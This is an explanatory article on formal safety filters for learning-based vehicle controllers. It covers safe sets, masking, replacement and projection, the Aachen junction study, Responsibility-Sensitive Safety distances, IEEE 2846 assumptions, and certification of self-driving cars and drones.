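# Formal action constraints for self-driving cars, autonomous vessels and drones: methods, evidence and certification

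## How a learning controller is kept within safe actions

A learning controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Engineers have trained such controllers to steer cars, ships, underwater vehicles and aircraft, and many perform well on average. But a controller that performs well on average can still issue a bad command, and one bad command among millions can kill someone. Nobody can predict which command will be bad by inspecting the numbers inside a neural network.

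One way to keep a learning controller within safe actions is to place a separate mathematical check, called a formal action constraint, between the controller and the vehicle. The check passes only commands from which the vehicle can still stay safe. Engineers call the component that applies it a safety filter or shield, and they can prove properties of this component without understanding the controller.

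Most learning controllers of this sort are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance to the next obstacle. The *action* is the command for one time step, such as an acceleration or a rudder angle. After each action, the learner receives a new state and a *reward*, a number that the designers define to be higher for better behaviour. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

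*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone that earns reward for reaching its target and loses some for hitting a building, while wind sometimes pushes it sideways. The learner knows none of this at first, so it has to explore by trying actions to find out what they do, and some of those actions end in a collision. After training, it mostly exploits what it has learned, but even if it rarely hits buildings, training does not guarantee that it never will. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the vehicle's motion.

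### Why penalties and cost limits leave a gap

Subtracting a large number from the reward for each crash does not guarantee that a learning controller will avoid crashes. Suppose an aggressive lane change earns one point more than waiting and causes a collision once in 100,000 attempts. With a penalty of 10,000 points per collision, the expected loss is a tenth of a point, so the policy with the highest expected reward changes lanes every time. A penalty of a million points reverses the choice, but only if the learner has estimated the collision rate correctly, and it can learn that rate only from collisions. If the penalty is high enough, the best policy may be to stay parked.

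Even a well-chosen penalty does not guarantee safe behavior in states that the learner rarely encountered in training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of several ways a safety term in the reward can fail. Designers may also overlook a detail that the learner then exploits, or the learner may learn to act safely but ignore the task.

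A second approach leaves the reward unchanged and limits the expected cost. The learner maximises reward subject to E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d, where c measures the safety violation in state x under action u and d is the limit. If c counts one for each collision and d is 0.001 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand satisfies the constraint. Setting d to zero would rule out such a policy in theory, but the learner only estimates the expectation from samples. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most implementations use a threshold above zero and offer no proofs about the resulting behaviour.

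Testing the finished controller can show that failures are rare only with a very large number of trials. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After fifty such trials, the bound is still 5.8%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and the result applies only to conditions like those tested.

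### The safe set

A constraint on actions avoids this averaging, but it must forbid actions that make a later collision unavoidable as well as those that cause one immediately. A car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall two metres ahead has not hit anything yet, but no command available to it will prevent the crash. Many collision-free states are unrecoverable in this way.

Engineers need the *safe set*, which contains the states from which at least one sequence of available actions keeps the vehicle safe from then on. This set is useful because it is *control invariant*. Write the motion of the vehicle as x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the present state, u the action, w a disturbance such as wind or a bump, and x′ the next state. A set S of collision-free states is control invariant if, for every x in S, there is an available action u such that f(x, u, w) also lies in S for every value of w within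 its assumed limits. The filter admits an action only if every next state it could lead to lies in S. If the vehicle starts in S, an admissible action exists at every step and keeps it in S, so by induction it never leaves.

In practice, engineers rarely know the whole safe set, so they work with a part of it that they can verify. Krasowski and colleagues allow the check to reject a harmless action but never to pass a dangerous one. This makes the controller more cautious than necessary, and if the check can verify very little, the car doesn't move.

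When the number of states is finite, a simple backward search finds the safe set. Koenighofer and colleagues divide their drone's world into grid cells and mark the cells with buildings as unsafe. They then mark every cell where the wind could push the drone into an already marked cell whichever way it chooses to fly. For example, in one cell next to a building, the drone can try to go north or east, but a gust can push it into the wall either way. They repeat this step until no new cells are marked, and the remaining cells form the safe set. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph of states and transitions, but a realistic environment can have an enormous number of states.

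Real vehicles move through continuous space, and there Schoellig and colleagues describe three ways to represent the safe set:

- Engineers can compute it in advance on a grid over all states, by a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This gives nearly the whole set, but the cost rises exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four.
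- They can describe it by a control barrier function, a formula that is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge.
- They can skip the set and have the computer search, at every step, for a backup plan that ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. Engineers call this a predictive safety filter.

Safety can also involve rules about order and timing, such as who gives way and for how long. Engineers write these constraints in temporal logic. In aviation, run-time assurance is the name for the wider arrangement of monitoring an untrusted function and keeping a trusted one ready to take over.

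### One car and one obstacle

In a simple example, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 35.5 m ahead. Every 0.1 s, the controller chooses whether to brake at the car's maximum of 6 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s².

A car at speed v that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to stop. The safe set is therefore all states in which the obstacle is at least v²/12 metres away. To check an action, the filter calculates the car's position and speed after 0.1 s, then compares the remaining distance to the obstacle with the stopping distance at that speed.

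| Action (m/s²) | Distance left after 0.1 s (m) | New speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 33.53 | 19.4 | 31.36 | admit |
| 0 | 33.50 | 20.0 | 33.33 | admit |
| +2 | 33.49 | 20.2 | 34.00 | reject |

If the car accelerates for one step, it has about half a metre less than the distance it needs to stop. The obstacle is still 33 m away, but even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle almost three seconds later at about 2.5 m/s. A check that looked only for a collision within the next step would have allowed this action and kept allowing similar ones until the car was about two metres from the obstacle.

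Now suppose the controller wants +2. There are three ways to enforce the constraint.

*Masking* removes +2 from the available actions, and the controller then chooses from those that remain. If the policy had assigned probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% to braking, holding and accelerating, the mask removes accelerating and rescales the other two to 40% and 60%.

*Replacement* lets the controller choose an action and, if that action is unsafe, swaps it for a known safe one, in this case full braking. Some designs instead pick at random from the actions that passed the check.

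*Projection* moves the unsafe choice to the nearest safe one. If the car can apply any acceleration between −6 and +2, the nearest safe value is the one at which the remaining distance exactly equals the stopping distance:

2 + 0.005a + (20 + 0.1a)²/12 = 35.5

The solution is a ≈ +0.49 m/s², so the car still speeds up, only less than the controller wanted.

The three differ in how much margin they leave for the next step, a tenth of a second later. Projection changes the controller's command least, but it leaves the car exactly on the edge of the safe set, where the only admissible action is full braking. Holding speed leaves 17 cm to spare, and the car must then brake at about 5.5 m/s² or harder. A step of full braking leaves more than two metres to spare, and the car could then accelerate gently again.

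The safe action that replaces an unsafe one can also be used to check the controller's choice. In the method of Thumm and colleagues, the computer makes a short plan at every step, consisting of one step of the controller's chosen action followed by a complete stop. It compares the space the robot could occupy during this plan with the space any obstacle could reach in the same time. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step and stores the planned stop. If they overlap, or if the computer can't find an answer, the robot carries out the last stop it stored, which has already passed the check.

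### The benchmark of 2022, and what came after

Krasowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich made the first side-by-side comparison of the three methods. The two small simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum upright (two state variables, one action) and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane under random pushes (six state variables, two actions). For each task they computed one control-invariant set in advance and used it for all three methods, so only the enforcement differed. They trained five versions of standard algorithms, each from ten random starting points, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

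No filtered controller left the safe set during or after training. On the pendulum, nearly all controllers, filtered or not, ended with a score of around −0.07, so that task revealed little difference between the methods. The differences were clearer on the quadrotor, where three of the five algorithms, without a filter, had mean violation rates between 0.94 and 0.96 in the flights after training. The table gives average quadrotor scores for three of the algorithms, where closer to zero is better. "Penalty" means that the learner also lost reward each time the filter intervened, and "replacement" means that the filter substituted a random safe action. PPO and TD3 are two widely used training algorithms.

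| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

Replacement performed best on average across all five algorithms, and this is the result people usually cite, but the ranking varied by algorithm. Masking performed best with TD3, and projection beat plain replacement with continuous PPO. The discrete PPO controller without any filter did as well as the best filtered one and had no violations in its 30 test flights. By the 3/n rule, however, 30 flights without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one flight in ten.

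Krasowski and colleagues give several plausible reasons why projection performed poorly, though none was tested separately. Projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which leaves few options at the next step, as with the car, and a controller that makes several unsafe choices in a row soon has almost none. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the optimisation without a solution, so projection needs a fallback. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one takes the learner into the interior of the set and lets it explore more widely. Replacement also intervened less often with a fourth algorithm, SAC, altering 5% of the actions, compared with 52% for projection.

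Masking had its own limitation for continuous actions, because the researchers shrank the full range of commands to a smaller box with the same centre. In the car example, the range from −6 to +2 m/s² is centred at −2. Once the car needs to brake at 5.5 m/s² or harder, −2 is unsafe, so no box with that centre can contain only safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) removes part of this restriction by extending continuous masking from boxes to more general shapes, and applies the method to four benchmark tasks.

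The penalty for interventions helped on average. With discrete PPO and projection, it cut the share of altered actions from 46% to 2%. It is less clear how far this carries over to other tasks. Thumm and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach a button among obstacles. A penalty of −0.01 changed nothing, while at −0.1 the robot learned to put avoiding the filter above everything else and did its job badly. They got better results by checking each action in full in advance and replacing it early if it would have forced an emergency stop.

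When the filter corrects an action, the learner can be trained on either the action it proposed or the one the vehicle carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends the executed action for the critic, the part of the learner that estimates how good an action is. The benchmark suggests that the better choice depends on the algorithm. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −0.06 when it learned from its own proposals and −1.14 when it learned from the executed actions, while TD3 scored −0.07 both ways. PPO's updates rely on actions chosen by its current policy, which the filter's corrections are not, whereas TD3 can also learn from actions chosen by other means.

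In the car example, projection changes requests for +0.6, +1 and +2 to +0.49. All three earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish +0.6, which was nearly right, from the other two. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with projection. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, or make it the last layer of the policy and pass the training signal back through it. Aliasing does more damage in the second case, because the projection removes the part of the signal that points across the edge of the safe set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the projection removes the whole signal and training stalls.

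The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which again distinguishes a proposed action of +0.6 from one of +2. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with such remedies, building the filter into the policy can match or beat leaving it outside. Projection's poor results in 2022 therefore probably had much to do with how the learners were trained, and they are weak evidence against projection itself. The choice among the three methods has little effect on safety, since all of them allow only verified actions, but it does affect how well the vehicle does its job.

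### What a guarantee depends on

Every proof of this kind shows that the vehicle stays safe if certain conditions hold. The car example shows that a small deviation can violate one of them. Suppose the car has just held its speed, with 33.50 m left and 33.33 m needed.

- The model of motion must cover what the real vehicle does. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m and hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues require a model whose predictions enclose every behaviour of the real system, with disturbances included. It can be much simpler than the real vehicle, as long as it errs on the side of caution.
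- Other road users must stay within the limits assumed for them. The example takes the obstacle to be stationary. If it rolls towards the car at 1 m/s, it uses up more than three metres during the stop.
- The sensors must report the state correctly, within a known error. An error of 20 cm is larger than the margin. If the perception system misses the obstacle altogether, the filter has nothing to check. Koenighofer and colleagues make the same point: a shield can keep the vehicle out of states marked as collisions, but it cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly.
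- The computer must finish in time. A result that arrives one step late costs two metres.
- The fallback must work, and it must lead somewhere safe. The brakes have to respond, and a standstill has to be an acceptable place to end up, which is true in a parking bay and doubtful on a level crossing.

The proof by induction also assumes that the vehicle starts inside the safe set. If something pushes the vehicle out of that set, the proof no longer applies, so the designers must decide beforehand what it will do. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

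The condition on other road users' behavior is the hardest to set. If a designer assumes the worst of everyone, there may be no action that passes the check, because another driver can always deliberately hit a stationary car. One common compromise is to change what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a crash that others made inevitable does not count against the vehicle.

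The other compromise is to accept a small probability of harm. In Koenighofer and colleagues' version, the filter allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. They tested this on a simulated drone that had a 5% chance in each cell of being blown off course. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone took a path between the buildings that was slightly wider than the riskiest route. It learned faster and collected more reward than with either no filter or a filter that allowed no risk. They also point out that the rule applies to each step separately, so a controller may take a permitted risk at every step, and the total risk over a journey can exceed ε.

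### From a proof to an approval

A guarantee holds only under its conditions, so designers need to specify the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which they built the system. These cover place, weather, traffic and the state of the equipment. For the car in the example, the domain might be dry roads, speeds up to 20 m/s, and brakes that have passed inspection. It should be stated alongside the proof, because each assumption in the proof has to hold throughout the domain. The vehicle must also detect when it is leaving the domain and have a safe response. If a filter relies on braking at 6 m/s², for example, the car must be able to detect rain, because it may not brake that hard on a wet road.

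A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim is one such as "this car will not run into stationary obstacles in its operational design domain". Other claims support the main one, each with suitable evidence. The proof supports the claim that the filter never passes an unsafe action, but it cannot support claims about brakes, sensors or processors, which need brake tests on worn tyres, measured detection rates and worst-case computing times, respectively.

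The case also has to show that the designers looked for the right dangers. Gao and colleagues describe one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers examine what happens if each command is missing, unsafe in the circumstances, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. The method is systematic, but it cannot guarantee that the engineers' picture of the system is complete.

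*Verification* establishes that a system, or a part of it, meets a written specification. The filter's specification is mathematical, and the proof shows that the filter meets it. *Certification* is a decision by an authority or another recognised body that a system meets the requirements for a given use, and it covers the specification as well as the product. A certifier may accept the proof and still refuse to certify the car, because the evidence for braking at 6 m/s² came from new tyres, or because stopping in the lane is not an acceptable fallback on the roads in question. Authorities also approve many systems that nobody has formally proved safe, based on tests, inspections and experience in service.

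## City driving: checking manoeuvres against braking distances

The obstacle in the braking example stood still, but most obstacles in a city are other cars, so a filter has to compute where they could go before it can determine which actions are safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff built such a filter for road junctions and tested it in simulation, using drone recordings of traffic in Aachen, Germany.

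Every 0.4 s, unless the car is still changing lanes, the learning controller picks a manoeuvre, and an ordinary planner turns it into a path. Each manoeuvre combines a lane (left, same or right), a direction at the next junction (up to three) and one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s², which makes 63 manoeuvres. The filter works by masking, which removes manoeuvres from the controller's options.

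### Where the other cars could be

The filter calculates another car's *reachable set*, which contains every position the car could be in after a given time, under stated limits on its motion. It does not predict which of these positions the driver will choose. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and cannot accelerate or brake harder than 8 m/s², the limit in the Aachen study. At constant speed, it would travel 20 m in two seconds. If only the acceleration limit is applied, it could be anywhere from 4 to 36 m ahead of its starting point.

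That range is too wide to be much use. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, describe how to narrow it by calculating three sets and keeping only the positions that all three allow:

- One set comes from the limit on acceleration in any direction.
- Another keeps the car in lanes it is allowed to use, forbids reversing, and limits its speed and engine power.
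- The last removes positions that certain vehicles could reach only by failing to keep a safe distance from the controlled car.

In the example, a car that may not reverse will be at least 6.3 m further on, because that is where it stops under full braking. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the filter allows for 20% speeding, as Wang and Althoff do, the car will be at most 30.6 m further on, ignoring the engine limit. Each set includes every movement a real car could make under the rules that set represents, so the overlap includes every lawful movement. The software also calculates positions for whole intervals of time, so that it doesn't miss collisions between two instants. When it detects a driver breaking one of the rules, it loosens or drops that rule while the violation lasts.

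Wang and Althoff compared this method with a simpler prediction, which assumes that the cars ahead stay in their lanes and brake as hard as they can. Both predictions were adequate over 0.4 s. Over a full second, one car changed lanes and left the area that the simpler method had predicted, but it stayed within the reachable set. They also tested an older filter that relied on the simpler prediction, and its share of unsafe runs grew with the planning period. The filter with reachable sets had no unsafe runs for any planning period tested.

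### Braking sets and lane changes

The car must still be in the safe set at the end of each plan. This set changes as obstacles move, and Wang and Althoff call the set at a given moment the *invariably safe set*.

Calculating the whole set takes too long, so Krasowski and colleagues use a part of it called the *invariably safe braking set*. A car at position s along its lane, with speed v, is in this set if it keeps to the speed limit and if, for every vehicle j ahead,

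s ≤ sⱼ − Δ

Here sⱼ is the predicted position of vehicle j, and Δ is the safe distance to it. Wang and Althoff calculate the safe distance as

Δ = v²/(2a) − vⱼ²/(2aⱼ) + δv

The first term is the car's braking distance at deceleration a, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead at deceleration aⱼ, and the third is the distance the car travels during its reaction time δ. A negative result counts as zero.

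To check a manoeuvre, the filter plans the path for the next 0.4 s and attaches a fallback to the end. It tries two fallbacks: braking fully to a standstill, or accelerating fully until the car has left the junction and then braking to a standstill. If the manoeuvre keeps to the present lane, the whole path, including the fallback, must stay inside the braking set for the vehicles ahead. For a lane change, the path must also stay inside the braking set of the new lane, where the filter considers all vehicles, including those behind. The filter rules out some manoeuvres before this check, such as a change into a lane that does not exist.

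### Crossing a junction

At a junction the danger comes from the side, so the filter needs another check. For each vehicle within 50 m, it finds the *conflict zone*, the stretch of the controlled car's lane that the other vehicle could cross. It then calculates the earliest time that vehicle could arrive and treats the zone as occupied from then on. A manoeuvre passes only if the car clears the zone before that time or stops short of the zone.

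Suppose the car from the earlier example is 30 m from the conflict zone. At a steady 10 m/s it would arrive in three seconds, but by accelerating within the same limits it could arrive in just under two. The controlled car is waiting at the edge of the zone and must travel 15 m to clear it. If it accelerates at 4 m/s² for 0.4 s and then at the full 8 m/s² under the fallback, it needs 2.1 s. The other car could therefore arrive before the zone is clear, so the filter rejects the manoeuvre. It would do so even if the controlled car had priority, because this filter has no rules about right of way.

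The controller may choose any manoeuvre that passes both checks. If none passes, the car carries out the fallback attached to its previous manoeuvre, and the learner loses ten points of reward. The robot in the previous section used its stored stop in the same way.

### No collisions, but few arrivals

Krasowski and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short scenes from three junctions. They removed one car from each scene and had the controller drive from that car's starting point to its end point. They used 70% of the scenes for training and the rest for testing. Each controller trained for 500,000 steps, which took about 24 hours with the filter. It gained 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 50 for a collision, and lost ten for running out of time.

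The baseline controller was trained in the same way, but the software removed only impossible manoeuvres from its options. The researchers also trained controllers with just one of the two safety checks. The table gives the share of test scenes in which each controller reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

| Controller | Bendplatz (four-way) | Frankenburg (four-way) | Heckstraße (T-junction) |
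|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Neither (baseline) | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |

These rates correspond to roughly 70 collisions in about 1,450 test scenes for the baseline, and none with both checks. But the fully filtered controller failed to reach its goal in at least seven scenes out of ten, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute mainly to their cautious assumptions. They left out a fourth, more complex junction because the filter took no account of signs and traffic lights, and the car mostly stood still. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes this as a general problem and explains that standing still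 may be the only action a filter can verify at a city junction unless engineers define safety tightly enough.

The junction check caused most of the drop in performance. The lane check on its own improved both figures at the two four-way junctions, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the controller learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. But at the T-junction, the lane check made both figures slightly worse. The difference was about three collisions in some 290 scenes, so it may be chance.

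The simulation was also easier than real city driving. It had no pedestrians or cyclists, nothing blocked the view, and the controller received the exact position and speed of every car. The researchers discarded scenes that began in an unsafe state or in which another car appeared close by during the first planning cycle. The absence of collisions is good evidence that the software does what the proof requires under these conditions, but not that it would do so at a junction where a parked van hides a cyclist.

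The same approach has much smaller drawbacks on motorways, where nobody crosses the road. Wang and Althoff trained a controller with a projection filter on 70% of 2,352 scenes from German motorways. During training, the controller never caused a collision or left the road. It also learned much faster than the same controller without a filter, which crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training.

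Computation speed was a weakness. Wang and Althoff describe their guarantees as real-time, but one check took 473 ms on average on a server, longer than the 400 ms the car has between replans. They expect a version written entirely in C++ to run faster. Krasowski and colleagues likewise think their Python program would need to be more efficient to run in a real car.

### The safe distance in RSS

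The best-known rule of this type is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software, so they propose rules that engineers can prove a car obeys.

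RSS has five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way even when it is yours, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first gives the minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula describes a bad case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately.

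- vρ is the distance that the rear car, at speed v, covers during its response time ρ.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates at the maximum rate a during that time.
- (v + aρ)²/(2b) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has now reached, where b is the least braking it promises to apply.
- u²/(2B) is the braking distance of the front car, which has speed u and brakes at no more than B. The formula subtracts it because the front car moves on while it brakes.

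Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, almost exactly the 40 m that the two-second rule for human drivers gives. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 36.75 m and the safe distance to 22.0 m.

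| Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 27.0 |
| 6 | unlimited | 47.0 |

The proof holds for every row as long as the assumed values are true. If a car follows at 22.0 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, then in the case the formula describes it hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Wang and Althoff's simulation uses far more optimistic values. Every vehicle can brake at 11.5 m/s², has a reaction time of 0.3 s and does not accelerate before braking, so two cars at 20 m/s on a straight road need a gap of only 6 m.

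If the gap falls below d, RSS requires a *proper response*. During the response time the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction, as for the safe set, because the proper response brings the car out of each dangerous situation without a collision. In heavy traffic the software can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and apply the strictest.

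RSS does not depend on how the car makes its other decisions, so it can supervise a learning controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, a form of run-time assurance. When the RSS condition fails, a trusted controller takes over, carries out the proper response, and returns control once there is some margin again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification and testing.

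*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that rely on computers outside the vehicle for part of their driving. Any delay on the connection adds to the response time. If the car itself brakes at 6 m/s², an extra 0.1 s of delay would raise the safe distance in the example from 22.0 to 24.8 m.

No single set of values suits all roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) gives the example of an icy hill, where a car needs far more room than on flat, dry asphalt. Nobody would want to ride in a car that always kept the distance needed on ice. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small regions with strict limits and proving the car safe in each, which requires the car to identify the region it is in.

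### Causing no collision and having no collision

The Aachen collision rates exclude crashes that the controlled car did not cause, such as when another car hit it from behind. They therefore measure *legal safety*, discussed in the previous section, which Wang and Althoff define as safety provided that other road users obey traffic law.

No car can meet a standard of zero collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and that it could avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

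The two standards can give very different results. When Wang and Althoff passed random actions through their filter, the car never caused a collision, but 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. Much of that figure is probably an artefact, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not brake for a car that was not in the recording, whereas most real drivers would brake.

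One objection to legal safety is that it shifts the blame. A manufacturer could call its car safe while people are being hurt in it, and could help write the rule that decides who was at fault. Mobileye's early publicity encouraged this interpretation. Its parent company, Intel, promised a vehicle that would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed", in an announcement reproduced by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. Highways Magazine quotes Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, as saying "the ability to assign fault is the key".

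RSS also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes. Mobileye explains that under the third rule, the car must give up its right of way if insisting on it would lead to a crash. Under the fifth, it must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if that means crossing a lane marking, as long as it can do so without hitting anyone else.

This answers the objection to the rules as written, but a filter can be legally safe without doing any of it. The fallbacks in the Aachen study only brake or accelerate. Wang and Althoff left out swerving because it added too few safe states to justify the extra computing time. Anyone judging such a car would therefore want to know how many collisions it had in total, as well as how many it caused.

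### Who chooses the numbers

Legal safety also depends on what behaviour it is reasonable to expect from other road users. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on this, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. A presentation of the draft defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

The standard describes common situations and lists the assumptions a safety model must include for each. For a car following another vehicle, the model must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. For a pedestrian near a crossing, it must assume limits on walking speed, on how quickly the person can change direction, and on response time. The standard has similar lists for overtaking, junctions, and road users hidden behind a bus or a building.

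But the standard doesn't set values for these limits or a pass mark, and the values can be hard to choose. In the working group's review of 30 publications, average walking speeds at crossings were around 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but the highest speed listed for someone running across a junction was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. A car that assumed everyone on the pavement might run that fast would hardly move. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits from the behaviour of road users in driving scenarios.

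IEEE's working group has since published a guide to choosing and validating the values, IEEE 3321-2024, and completed an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a-2025. The standard still does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and a car that complies with it is not necessarily safe overall.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the assumed values, because a stricter assumption makes the proof cover more cases but slows traffic. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allows the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the RSS example where the car itself brakes at 6 m/s², the German value gives a safe distance of 27.0 m.

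### What companies disclose

Mobileye says that the driving policy in its autonomous vehicles is based on RSS. It aims for this policy never to cause a crash, and it handles perception errors separately by running a camera system alongside an independent system based on radar and lidar. The formula and the five rules are public, and a 2019 Chinese industry standard builds on them. Mobileye's web pages on RSS do not list the braking and response-time values that its own vehicles use.

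These vehicles are already being tested on the road. According to Mobileye (2026), its system accounts for more than 60% of the valid German permits for testing Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human help within a defined domain. Just Auto reports that the company also plans a robotaxi service with about 100 vehicles in a large American city in 2027. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review. The review covered the company's processes and responsibilities, and Mobileye did not mention RSS in its announcement.

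The chip maker NVIDIA combines its learned driving model, Alpamayo, with ["independent safety checks"]. Constellation Research describes the first version as a ten-billion-parameter model that takes in video and outputs an explanation of its reasoning, and reports that NVIDIA's full system adds a "policy and safety evaluator" and conventional driving software. NVIDIA's safety report recommends guardrails around generative driving models and mentions the company's work on IEEE 2846, but it describes the checks only in general terms. Unlike Mobileye's, NVIDIA's description includes no formula that outsiders can try with their own numbers.

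## A learned cruise controller tested on a real car

Krasowski and colleagues tested their junction filter only in simulation, but engineers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville have put a simpler filter on a real car. *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment in which a control barrier function supervised a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

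The freely available record of this experiment contains no results, such as how often the supervisor intervened or what gaps the car kept. It also omits which car and road the group used and what the controller had learned to do. Three of the four authors also worked on a highway test of 100 cars with learned controllers, described in Jang, Lichtle and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening*. Those controllers were meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The supervised controller may have had the same purpose, but that is a guess. The group has published results from two other road tests of a barrier function, and these are the best guide to how such a supervisor performs in traffic.

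### The barrier condition

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car when it comes up behind a slower one. Suppose the safety rule is to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, the leader. Engineers write the margin as a function:

h = s − 1.8v

Here s is the gap in metres and v is the car's own speed in metres per second. The margin h is positive when the car is further back than the rule requires and negative when it is too close.

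A rule that h must never decrease would be too strict, because the car could never close up on the leader at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition, which in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. With α at 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 10 m/s, and a margin of 2 m at up to 1 m/s. A car that starts with a positive margin always keeps one, because even if the margin shrinks as fast as the condition allows, h falls as h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

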